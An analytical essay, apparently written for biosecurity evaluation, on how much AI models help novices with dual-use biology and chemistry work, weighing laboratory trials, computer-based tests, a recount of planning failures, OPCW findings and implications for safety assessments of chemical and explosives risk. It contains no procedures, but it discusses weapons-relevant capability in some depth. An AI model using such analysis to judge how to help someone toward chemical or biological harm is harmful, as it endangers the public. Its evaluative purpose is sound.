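AI makes a much bigger difference when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 biology novices worked on difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for some problems. People with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

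That figure compares odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. But the novices with AI beat experts, who had the internet and no AI, on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a test of practical virology questions, for example, the novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, and the experts scored 22.2 per cent.

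The AI models often did even better alone than novices did using them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 60.5 per cent alone, compared with 42.2 per cent for novices using AI. Zhang and colleagues think the novices didn't use the models as well as they could have, partly because they didn't trust the models enough.

The fourfold gain may not be a gain in human ability, because a person taking a written test can pass on the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs that many responses contained text the models had written, which is closer to automation than to advice. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the answer by hand, so people who gain a great deal on a quiz may gain much less there, even with the same models. Zhang and colleagues say that how their results carry over to the laboratory is an urgent, open question.

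The one exception to the pattern was a long planning problem, on which the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group (53.4 against 58.2 per cent). The researchers suspect that giving everyone the main scientific paper on the subject removed the advantage of having a model to find the information. If so, much of what AI offers a novice is quicker access to published information. Mistakes in how they ran that problem make it hard to be sure.

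The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45 per cent of the time and those without it about 35 per cent. In a laboratory, a beginner can lose days of work to a confident mistake before the results reveal it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The share who would succeed with AI depends on the share who would succeed with only the internet. If 10 per cent could write a feasible protocol with the internet, about 34 per cent could with AI. If half could, the share with AI would be about 82 per cent.

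The institute counted a protocol as feasible if it scored at least five out of ten on a scale that deducts points for missing essentials, and it checked the scale by trying some protocols in a real laboratory. This is good evidence that AI helps people write a workable plan, but not that they could carry it out themselves.

UK AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with access to an AI model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for either statement, though it says it hopes to publish more. Some novices also succeeded with AI in the Cambridge trial, where four completed the core tasks, but five did so without it.

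The link between heavier use and success is also ambiguous. More advice may have helped more, but keen and organised people may both ask more questions and do better work, and someone whose experiment is going well has more to ask about. The Cambridge researchers found no clear sign of the same link on the cell task, but their estimate was too uncertain to contradict the institute's.

Results from computer-based tests have also changed over time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement in planning accuracy compared with using the internet. It also cites a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues, using models from 2025, found a large difference. The studies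 used different tasks and participants, so these results don't establish a trend. Still, a null result with one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, including in the laboratory trials.

### Beginners or trained people?

Some critics of the Cambridge trial think it tested the wrong people. They argue that AI is least likely to help beginners, who don't know what to ask and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. People with partial training can do both, and may need help with only the part they don't know. If AI helps trained people first, a trial that looks for success among beginners will detect the danger late. The chemists who made Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons had advanced degrees, which supports the critics' view.

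One argument for focusing on beginners is that there are far more untrained people than trained ones. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, a country of 60 million would have about 60 such people, but there would be only about a one in ten chance that any of its 100,000 trained biologists was among them. On that reasoning, even a small improvement in beginners' chances could matter more than a large one in experts'. The calculation assumes that training and intent are unrelated and that people act alone, which was not true of Aum.

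Trained people wouldn't necessarily gain more from AI, either. They can use the advice better but need less of it. Those who already have the physical skill, like the airline pilots, may lack only the knowledge that a chatbot can put into words, and very experienced people may already have most of that knowledge. If so, the biggest gains would go to people between beginners and experts, such as a graduate moving into an unfamiliar branch of her own subject.

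Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial that could settle this. Hong and colleagues mention recent demonstrations of AI systems working successfully with trained researchers, but demonstrations lack a comparison group. Active Site says the method could extend to PhD students and practical chemistry, which would fill two gaps.

Trials with trained people are harder to run. Righetti expects teams of experts to be more difficult to recruit than novices. He adds that success is easy to define for an established procedure but hard to define for original research, and that sensitive research needs closer supervision. Experts also differ much more than beginners do, so two randomly chosen groups may not match. One solution would be to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare her results. Half of the experts would start with AI, so that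 practice on the first task favoured neither condition. Such a trial would also need experts who can leave their own work for weeks, whereas the Cambridge trial could hire undergraduates by the hour over the summer.

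## Did those beginners lack skill or good advice?

A beginner can fail at a laboratory task by choosing the wrong plan or by carrying out the right plan badly. The Cambridge trial, in which 153 novices worked at the bench for eight weeks with or without AI, mainly counted who finished each task, so we can't tell from that count which problem caused the failures.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the trial as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge holds beginners back, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough to help. If the first group is right, a better chatbot may change little, but if the second is right, the trial mostly measured the faults of models that companies have since replaced.

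This kind of ambiguity is familiar to biologists. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that leaves cells with less of some protein. Measuring the amount of protein doesn't show whether the treatment stops the cells from making it or causes them to break it down faster, so finding out takes a further experiment.

For a laboratory task, the two causes multiply:

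$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{sound plan}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{sound plan})$$

The last term is the chance that someone succeeds once she has a sound plan. Suppose one in five apprentice bakers produces a decent loaf. They may all have had a good recipe that only a fifth of them could follow, or half may have had a good recipe that two-fifths of those could follow. Both cases produce the same number of loaves, so telling them apart requires checking which recipe each baker used.

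### One task, counted again

Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, compared participants' conversations with the AI models against their laboratory notebooks for one of the trial's tasks, assembling DNA. It was the only task on which fewer people succeeded with AI (12 of 77) than without it (14 of 76).

Participants had to choose the right materials from a stock list and a suitable method before doing any handwork. The team chose to check this decision because everything afterwards depended on it, they expected the models to get it right given enough information, and the notebooks recorded what people had used. Luca Righetti had described this kind of checking as an unsolved problem in a February 2026 article for METR, since someone has to go through hundreds of pages to find the models' errors.

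In the original analysis, Hong and colleagues counted people as having chosen correctly if they requested the correct materials. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 chose correctly, but only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) finished the task. The other 44 seemed to have known what to use but been unable to make it work, which looks like a severe lack of hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were right, so they didn't necessarily know which ones they needed. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

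| What happened to the 60 people who requested materials | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong materials | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right materials but the wrong method | Not counted separately | 4 |
| Had a sound plan but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the recount, 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of them also used the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, about twice the original success rate. Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

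The recount does not change the trial's main result, because the number of people who finished is the same. The weak advice was not entirely surprising either, since Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. The recount adds the number of people who ended up with a plan that couldn't work.

Counting only the last attempt probably makes planning look somewhat worse than it was. Someone might have chosen the right materials, made a mistake in handling them, blamed the materials and switched to the wrong ones. The recount would class her as a bad planner, although her first mistake was in execution. Researchers could use the notebooks to find out how often this happened, and a count based on each person's best plan would be a useful check.

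The conversations show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, but a participant could also have made a wrong choice after ignoring a good answer or leaving out information that the model needed. Total use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that AI models process), so some participants can't have received much advice, good or bad.

The internet group's results are a reason not to blame the chatbots too much. If the models had led people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, the people without AI should have done a lot better, but they did better by only two. The two groups also requested the right materials at similar rates by the original, more lenient count. Probably the choice was hard for beginners wherever they looked for help, and the models of mid-2025 didn't make it much easier. This fits Zhang and colleagues' computer-based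 study, in which AI greatly improved novices' answers but most were still wrong.

Advice may have mattered more on another of the trial's tasks, keeping human cells alive. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for that task from the models, and AI users had their clearest advantage on it. They had no advantage on the task where the advice was bad. With only two tasks to compare, this is suggestive at most.

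### If every plan had been right

The recount gives a rough estimate of how many people would have succeeded with good advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had started from a sound plan and 41 per cent had carried it out, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is about a third of the 77 people in the AI group. The group would then have had 11 more successes than the internet group, instead of two fewer.

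Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate could be "as high as 41%", and they accept that nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway. The estimate treats people with good and bad plans as equally skilled with their hands, but they probably weren't. Someone who worked out the right plan despite poor advice may also have been more careful, more persistent or quicker to notice problems.

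In the trial, participants who scored one standard deviation higher (the usual spread between people) on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding with the human cells, a task that depends heavily on careful handling. Reasoning ability presumably helps with planning too, so the good planners were probably better than average at hands-on lab work.

The size of the overestimate depends on how much worse the other 31 people would have been at carrying out a sound plan. If they had been half as likely to manage it, about six of them would have succeeded, making the total 18. If none of them could have done it, the total would have stayed at 12 and better advice would have made no difference. So 25 is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

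But a person working from a plan that can't succeed fails every time, no matter how well she does the handwork, so she can't use the result to improve her technique. With a sound plan from the first week, people might have learned more from each attempt, and more than 41 per cent might have succeeded. Nobody has measured this effect, and it seems unlikely to outweigh the difference between the two sets of people.

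The 41 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people. The true rate for people like them could plausibly be between about 26 and 59 per cent. Applying those rates to the 31 others would give a total of 20 to 30 successes among all 60, before any allowance for the 31 being less able.

### The people who failed with a sound plan

Seventeen of the 29 people with the right materials and method (59 per cent) still failed. They had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and a chatbot to consult when something went wrong. Good planning advice would have removed one obstacle for many participants, but most of those who got past it failed for another reason.

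That obstacle was not necessarily a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues' count of sound plans covers only the choice of materials and method. A person could get both right and then follow a wrong instruction about a later step, misread a result, or run out of time. A lack of good advice may therefore also explain some of the 17 failures. The split between planning and execution only approximates the split between advice and skill.

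The pass mark was also strict, requiring two finished products, both exactly right. Hong and colleagues report that 22 people in the AI group got at least one of the two right or nearly right, compared with 18 in the internet group. So at least ten AI users came fairly close but failed to finish. They may have made a small mistake or run out of time, which is easier to overcome than being unable to do the work at all.

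Bad advice can also do harm because beginners lack skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they can't tell when an instruction is wrong. In that sense, the 31 people with unworkable plans lacked both good advice and the judgement to recognise bad advice. Better models could still get them past this decision, because a beginner who receives the right answer doesn't need to spot a wrong one.

SecureBio had already published the essay by Jia and colleagues calling the tacit knowledge barrier a myth, so the recount supports a position the organisation held beforehand. The interpretation therefore needs more care than the counts, which come from what people wrote in their notebooks. The team concludes only that model mistakes may partly explain the lack of uplift and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

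### What newer models would change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that the older models did much worse with poorly written questions. They suggest that a future trial with more advanced models could therefore find greater uplift.

Models' improvement at answering poor questions may matter as much as their improvement in accuracy. Test questions for AI models usually come from experts, who use the right terms and include the relevant facts. A beginner may leave out a crucial detail because she doesn't know it matters. A model that answers well only when an expert asks will therefore do much better in tests than it does for a beginner at the bench.

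Newer models still give imperfect laboratory advice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test published in September by the company Gamow Labs, used 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each AI system received the records that existed at the time of each decision and had to say what the laboratory should do next. Biologists had checked the tasks, and answers earned marks for matching what the laboratory had decided. The two best systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about two-fifths of the marking criteria, and the other three met between 18 and 30 per cent.

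Those scores probably understate how useful the systems would be to a beginner. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that proved too easy, which lowers scores, and a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's would have lost marks. Deciding where a research project should go next is also harder than choosing materials for an established task. Reilly and colleagues found that the systems interpreted earlier experiments well, and that one-sentence hints were enough to show the systems had the knowledge they needed. But a novice, unlike an expert, often can't supply such a hint.

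Rodriguez and colleagues have good evidence that newer models would give beginners a better plan for this task, but only a laboratory trial can show how many beginners would then succeed. Batalis points out that even if a model can find errors added to published laboratory protocols, that is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial. Active Site, which ran the first trial, has said it intends to repeat the method. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed largely agreed on a low prediction for a 2026 repeat, with a median of 7 per cent and the middle half of the answers between 6 and 7.5 per cent. But they answered before the recount, when nearly everyone who requested materials still appeared to have chosen correctly.

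The recount would justify only a somewhat higher forecast, because a better plan for one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose 13 more people in the AI group had succeeded at the DNA task, making 25. Four of the original 12 also completed the other two core tasks. If the extra 13 had done so at the same rate, about eight people would have completed all three, or 10 per cent of the group. But only ten of the 65 people who failed the DNA task succeeded at both of the others. At that rate, the total would have been six, or 8 per cent.

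## Can AI modelling replace practice in chemistry and explosives?

The laboratory trials of AI advice have all been in biology, so the fullest assessment of what AI might change in chemistry comes from OPCW's working group on AI, which reported in March 2026. Its 15 members, drawn from universities, industry and OPCW's scientific board, spent 2025 reviewing research and hearing 26 presentations. They ran no experiments, so their conclusions are expert judgement. OPCW deals with toxic chemicals, so applying its findings to explosives is extrapolation.

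### What the OPCW's advisers concluded

The group looked separately at predicting what a chemical will do and at producing it. Software can now estimate many properties of a substance, such as its toxicity or how easily it evaporates, before anyone has made it. The group cites a well-known study in which a commercial drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. The group is concerned that such software reduces the expertise needed to identify dangerous chemicals. But the study produced only predictions, and someone would still have to make a substance to find out whether the prediction about it was right.

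Drug development shows roughly how far prediction can take a chemist. A new medicine usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and the group reports that AI has cut the early stages to as little as two or three years in some cases. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the company BenevolentAI identified an existing drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment in 48 hours, but doctors then had to find out whether it worked. The comparison with misuse is loose, because much of the remaining time in drug development goes on testing medicines in people, not on bench work. Still, it shows that a fast prediction may barely shorten the slow part of a project.

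The group was more cautious about how much has changed in production. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025), the members studying automation agreed that September that cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up still meant that handling toxic chemicals took substantial human expertise, which limited the immediate risk of misuse. The final report, six months later, put more weight on the trend towards automation. It describes automated equipment as increasingly commercial and modular, and expects people to rely less on tacit expertise as it spreads. Both judgements can be true, but the first is reassuring only until automation reduces the need for that expertise, and the group gives no date for when that might happen.

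In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation of the findings, Hotchkiss and Mousannif give the main lesson as "AI should augment expertise, not replace it". This is advice about how to use AI, and it doesn't settle whether AI could replace expertise for someone who ignores the advice.

### Simulators built with AI

Older training simulators follow a fixed script. The group explains that AI can change the scenario in response to what the trainee does, adjust the difficulty, and analyse data such as movement, gaze and heart rate to give feedback afterwards. It says that such training can be "far more effective than traditional methods".

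The group's only evidence for that last claim is an argument about the quality of the feedback. To show that the training was more effective, a study would have to compare how inspectors trained each way perform on a real task. Feedback helps learners, as it probably did in the Illinois flight trainer, but a trainee can get excellent feedback on a simulated task and still perform badly on the real one.

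The group is more convincing on the limitations of virtual training, partly because it is otherwise enthusiastic about it. A virtual exercise leaves out most of the heat, the weight of the equipment and the fear. Trainees may treat it as a game or come away overconfident. The group concludes that virtual training "cannot replace physical training entirely", and that inspectors still need hands-on practice at skills such as taking samples, decontamination and putting on protective equipment quickly. It also wants them to keep training with real chemical warfare agents under controlled conditions, because no immersive exercise can reproduce that. Live-agent training is dangerous and presumably expensive, so OPCW would have good reason to drop it if its advisers thought virtual training could replace it.

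The chemical training systems that the group describes teach people to respond to an incident. An Italian military school uses one to train military and civilian responders, and a related system will teach investigators to examine a simulated crime scene. Even if a trial showed that these skills carried over perfectly, it wouldn't show that a simulator can teach someone to do chemistry. The closest evidence on that point comes from virtual laboratories in schools and universities, where students who had prepared on a screen mostly did reasonably well at short, easy tasks.

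AI might also improve how simulators model the behaviour of materials. The group says models can already simulate in real time how a chemical disperses and reacts. But models learn from data, and data are scarcest for rare and dangerous substances. The group notes that little public information exists on some of the chemicals the treaty's members added to its strictest list in 2020. It proposes using AI to predict their properties, but only as a first indication. Carolina Horta Andrade, a Brazilian chemist who spoke to the group, said of models in general that better data improve them more than a cleverer algorithm does.

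A simulator for such a substance would therefore probably be least accurate where real practice is most dangerous. The learner could not notice the errors, because a simulation can only be checked against the real thing. AI-built simulators look like a better form of preparation for learning practical chemistry, but nobody has published evidence that they can replace practice.

### Advice that can see the bench

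A photograph can supply some of the details that beginners leave out when they describe a problem in words. UK AISI has measured how well models answer questions that combine an image with text. It wrote the questions to imitate a novice who gets stuck while following a laboratory procedure, for example because a sample looks contaminated or an instrument gives a puzzling reading.

The institute put three sets of questions to every model, 20 times each. Human experts scored 42, 48 and 64 per cent on the three sets. Until 2025 the models' answers were far worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give. The institute first saw models beat the experts in mid-2025.

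This is the institute's most interesting result for the argument about tacit knowledge. Polanyi counted recognition as a tacit skill, and software that can tell from a picture what has gone wrong does a little of what he thought required guided experience. If beginners can rely on the software's judgement whenever they need it, they may not have to develop their own.

The result has limits. The institute doesn't name the three tasks, and its general examples of what models can interpret include both glassware and bacterial colonies, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the tasks was in chemistry. A still picture also leaves out smell, sound, resistance and change over time. And the test begins after someone has noticed a problem and taken a useful picture of it, whereas beginners may not notice when they need to ask.

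The institute also tests models on written questions and scores chemistry and biology separately. Each subject has more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique.

| Type of written question | Experts in chemistry | Experts in biology | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 48% | 38% | Up to 60% above the biology experts, with chemistry catching up |
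| Troubleshooting only | 38% | 44% | Almost 90% above the biology experts |

The percentages in the last column are relative. A model that beats a score of 38 per cent by 60 per cent gets about 61 per cent of the marks, and one that beats 44 per cent by 90 per cent gets about 84 per cent. The institute writes in its summary that models' results in chemistry are "fast catching up" with those in biology. It has also tested models at writing laboratory procedures in subjects including chemistry, and they now outperform experts at this task. The scores cover models released up to October 2025, and current ones are probably better.

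The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. The institute's experts were people with PhDs or "equivalent professionals", such as somebody with at least four years' experience in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a great deal and still be a poor judge of a failed experiment. Experts would also do worse on hundreds of questions outside their speciality than in their own laboratory. Other AI models marked the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to check these markers. The models may still be good at chemistry, but "better than experts" describes their results on one set of questions against one group of people.

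The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) described these results as a picture of what frontier systems can and cannot currently do. The institute is more careful, warning that its tests don't capture everything that will determine a model's real-world effect, and that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. It describes its laboratory check of written procedures in connection with biology.

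There is a little evidence from real chemistry. Mariella Steinöcker, a master's student at Vienna University of Technology, worked with the Austrian Armed Forces to see whether AI planning software gives usable advice about chemicals controlled by the Chemical Weapons Convention. She tested a small selection of its suggestions in the laboratory. According to the OPCW, some worked and others failed, either because the software was wrong or because of problems in the practical work. She concluded that the software has potential but limited applicability, and that easier access and steady improvement are lowering the barriers to misuse.

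Her study is useful because she tested AI suggestions in practice, and she found the same mixture of bad plans and bad execution that Rodriguez and colleagues found among the Cambridge beginners. But she was a trained chemist and had no comparison group, so the study can't show how an untrained person would have done, or whether the software was any better than a library.

The only published account of beginners working with an AI system that could see the bench is still that of the early set-up at Los Alamos, which used a model now at least two generations old. So there is fairly strong evidence that AI can give good advice about a photograph, but almost none that beginners do better work as a result.

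### Laboratory automation

Commercial cloud laboratories already do the handwork for their customers. The RAND study that the OPCW's working group relied on found 15 organisations running them. The group describes a move from custom-built research systems to standard, reusable parts. It also cites a review which found that cost, intellectual property and safety make the long-term path of self-driving laboratories hard to predict.

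Some systems fall between advice and automation. Luke Rogers, of the American company On Demand Pharmaceuticals, told the group about software that guides staff, including non-experts, through making medicines. In a six-month pilot the company delivered about 12,000 doses of seven drugs. In discussing possible misuse, members noted that guided production makes the work more approachable but that the initial design still takes expertise. So specialists had already done the difficult thinking and set up the facility where staff worked. The company's experience is good evidence that an organisation with experts can get useful work from people without much training, but it doesn't show what those people could do without the organisation.

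Researchers mostly report that automated laboratories run more experiments, faster and more consistently. They rarely report what happens when an untrained person uses one, although the group cites a perspective article suggesting that remote access could open these laboratories to people with little hands-on experience. An untrained customer also has to know what to ask for. The 31 Cambridge participants whose plans couldn't have worked would still have failed if a robot had carried out their plans perfectly.

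The group discusses controls on access because customers who don't need skill still need permission. It also wants governments to agree on digital warning signs to supplement the physical ones inspectors have traditionally looked for, such as purchases of materials. Hotchkiss and Mousannif list this change in warning signs among the group's main findings.

Of the three, automation comes closest to replacing practice in the tasks it covers, much as an autopilot replaces a pilot's hands in level flight. In chemistry, it covers far fewer tasks than people sometimes assume. In a discussion of automated and self-driving laboratories, the working group's members said that toxic chemicals still require substantial human expertise.

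### Which kinds of tacit knowledge are exposed?

| Route | Weak tacit knowledge | Somatic tacit knowledge | Communal tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-built simulators | Exposed, if the designers knew it and included it | Partly, and only with realistic equipment | Slightly, through team exercises |
| Advice that can see the bench | Most exposed | Hardly, except by helping a learner understand mistakes | Partly, where it answers questions a colleague would have answered |
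| Automation | Partly, since the machine's makers supply some of it | Not needed for steps the machine does | Moves to the staff who run the machines |

These entries are judgements, since nobody has measured the effect of AI on each kind separately. The best supported is that weak tacit knowledge is the most likely to be affected. Models learn from an enormous amount of writing, including informal explanations of what manuals leave out. Their high scores on troubleshooting questions are consistent with having absorbed much of this material.

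Whether a model is likely to learn unwritten knowledge depends on why nobody wrote it down. If people just hadn't thought to mention something, a model can learn it once a few of them post it on a forum. A model is much less likely to have learned something that a small group has kept secret, and knowledge about weapons is more likely than most to be secret. Test questions from ordinary science can't show how large this difference is.

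Somatic tacit knowledge is the hardest kind for simulators and advice to replace, because a learner gets it by doing. It may not be a lasting barrier, though, since beginners can pick up some manual techniques quickly. An adviser who supplies everything else may be enough when the handwork in a task is easy, but when it is hard the learner will still need to practise, however good the advice.

A person working alone can ask a chatbot about several specialities, which makes up for some of a team's communal knowledge. The chatbot doesn't share the labour, though, or notice when two people are working from different versions of a plan. The iGEM student who gave up on laboratory work might have got answers from a chatbot when teammates were too busy, but it wouldn't have given the team a reason to risk its schedule on a learner.

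### No published trial

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether AI helps people do practical chemistry or work with explosives. The trials of virtual chemistry laboratories used ordinary teaching software, not AI advisers. The public results don't even include separate computer-based scores for explosives, because UK AISI reports on chemistry as a whole.

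Without published trials, public statements about AI uplift in chemistry rest on test scores, expert opinion and analogies with biology. The lack of trials doesn't show that the risk is small, and governments may have run studies that they can't publish. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the real-world risk from biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to producing them. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), which drew on five expert workshops, includes better ways of assessing these risks among the things the United States still needs to study.

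### Would the results from biology carry over?

Danzig and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both think chemistry depends less on a feel for the material than biology does. If they are right, more of the skill in chemistry may be possible to put into words, so good advice from AI should help more than it does in biology. But much of what people have put into words is already on the internet, so beginners without AI might also do better in chemistry, leaving less for AI to add.

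The Cambridge figures can't settle this. Their pooled estimate was that AI raises a beginner's success rate about 1.4-fold on tasks that many beginners failed. If 80 per cent of beginners succeeded at an easier task with the internet alone, a 1.4-fold improvement would take them to 112 per cent, which is impossible. The size of the uplift depends on how hard the task is without help, and nobody has measured that for chemistry.

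The Cambridge beginners also worked with harmless materials. They could try again as often as they liked, and lost a few days when they failed. With hazardous materials, a mistake can injure the learner or someone nearby, and an injury may end the attempt.

A simple model shows how this changes the value of advice. Imagine someone teaching himself to fly without an instructor. On each flight he has a probability $p$ of mastering the landing and a probability $q$ of a serious crash, and otherwise he comes down shaken and tries again. His chance of learning to land before he crashes is

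$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.05, the chance is two in three. On a simulator, where $q$ is zero, he would get there in the end. Good advice that doubled $p$ would raise his chance to 80 per cent. Bad advice that doubled $q$ would cut it to 50 per cent. (The model assumes that he doesn't improve between flights, which is too gloomy.)

Wrong advice mostly wastes time in a harmless task, but in a dangerous one it can end the learning altogether. A model's accuracy therefore matters more in chemistry than the biology trials can show. Models that are often confidently wrong would hold dangerous beginners back more than in biology, and models that are rarely wrong would help them more. Results from mid-2025 systems, which made frequent mistakes, are a poor guide to which effect current models would have.

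Danger might also affect people in ways the formula leaves out. Frightened beginners may work more slowly and carefully, make more mistakes, or give up. A harmless chemistry trial would not measure these effects, even if someone ran one.

### Inexperience and test scores in safety assessments

Companies and governments that assess AI models often have to decide how much weight to give the user's lack of skill. It deserves some weight, because most of the Cambridge beginners failed at most of the harder tasks, with or without AI, and capable people in state programmes have taken years to learn.

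But inexperience is a poor safeguard to rely on alone. It is temporary, as the Norwegian attacker showed by working with real materials until he had learned enough. Some people who want to cause harm are already trained, as Aum Shinrikyo's chemists were. Where a machine does the work, the user's clumsiness may not matter. A beginner who fails with something dangerous may also injure himself and his neighbours instead of his intended victims. OPCW's working group counts insufficient expertise and over-reliance on automated outputs among the causes of misuse, alongside malice.

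Assessors may also be relying on inexperience to prevent misuse in the fields where other protections are weakest. UK AISI found that companies' protections against misuse had improved most for biology and much less in other areas. If assessors assume that the difficulty of the work protects the public in chemistry, companies have less reason to strengthen their protections there.

Test scores mislead in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues measured a roughly fourfold gain on computer-based tasks, but the gain in the Cambridge laboratory was much smaller and could have been zero. A company that treated the fourfold gain as a measure of practical ability would greatly overstate how much its model had helped beginners. If it then found that beginners couldn't do the work, it might dismiss the next high score as well.

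A model's high score is still a reason to investigate further. It shows that the model probably has the knowledge, so missing information is a less likely reason for beginners to fail, but it doesn't show whether they can use that knowledge. Nobody has measured this for chemistry and explosives, so assessors currently have to rely on judgement. They should say so when they publish a conclusion, and should not present users' low skill or a model's high score as if it were that measurement.
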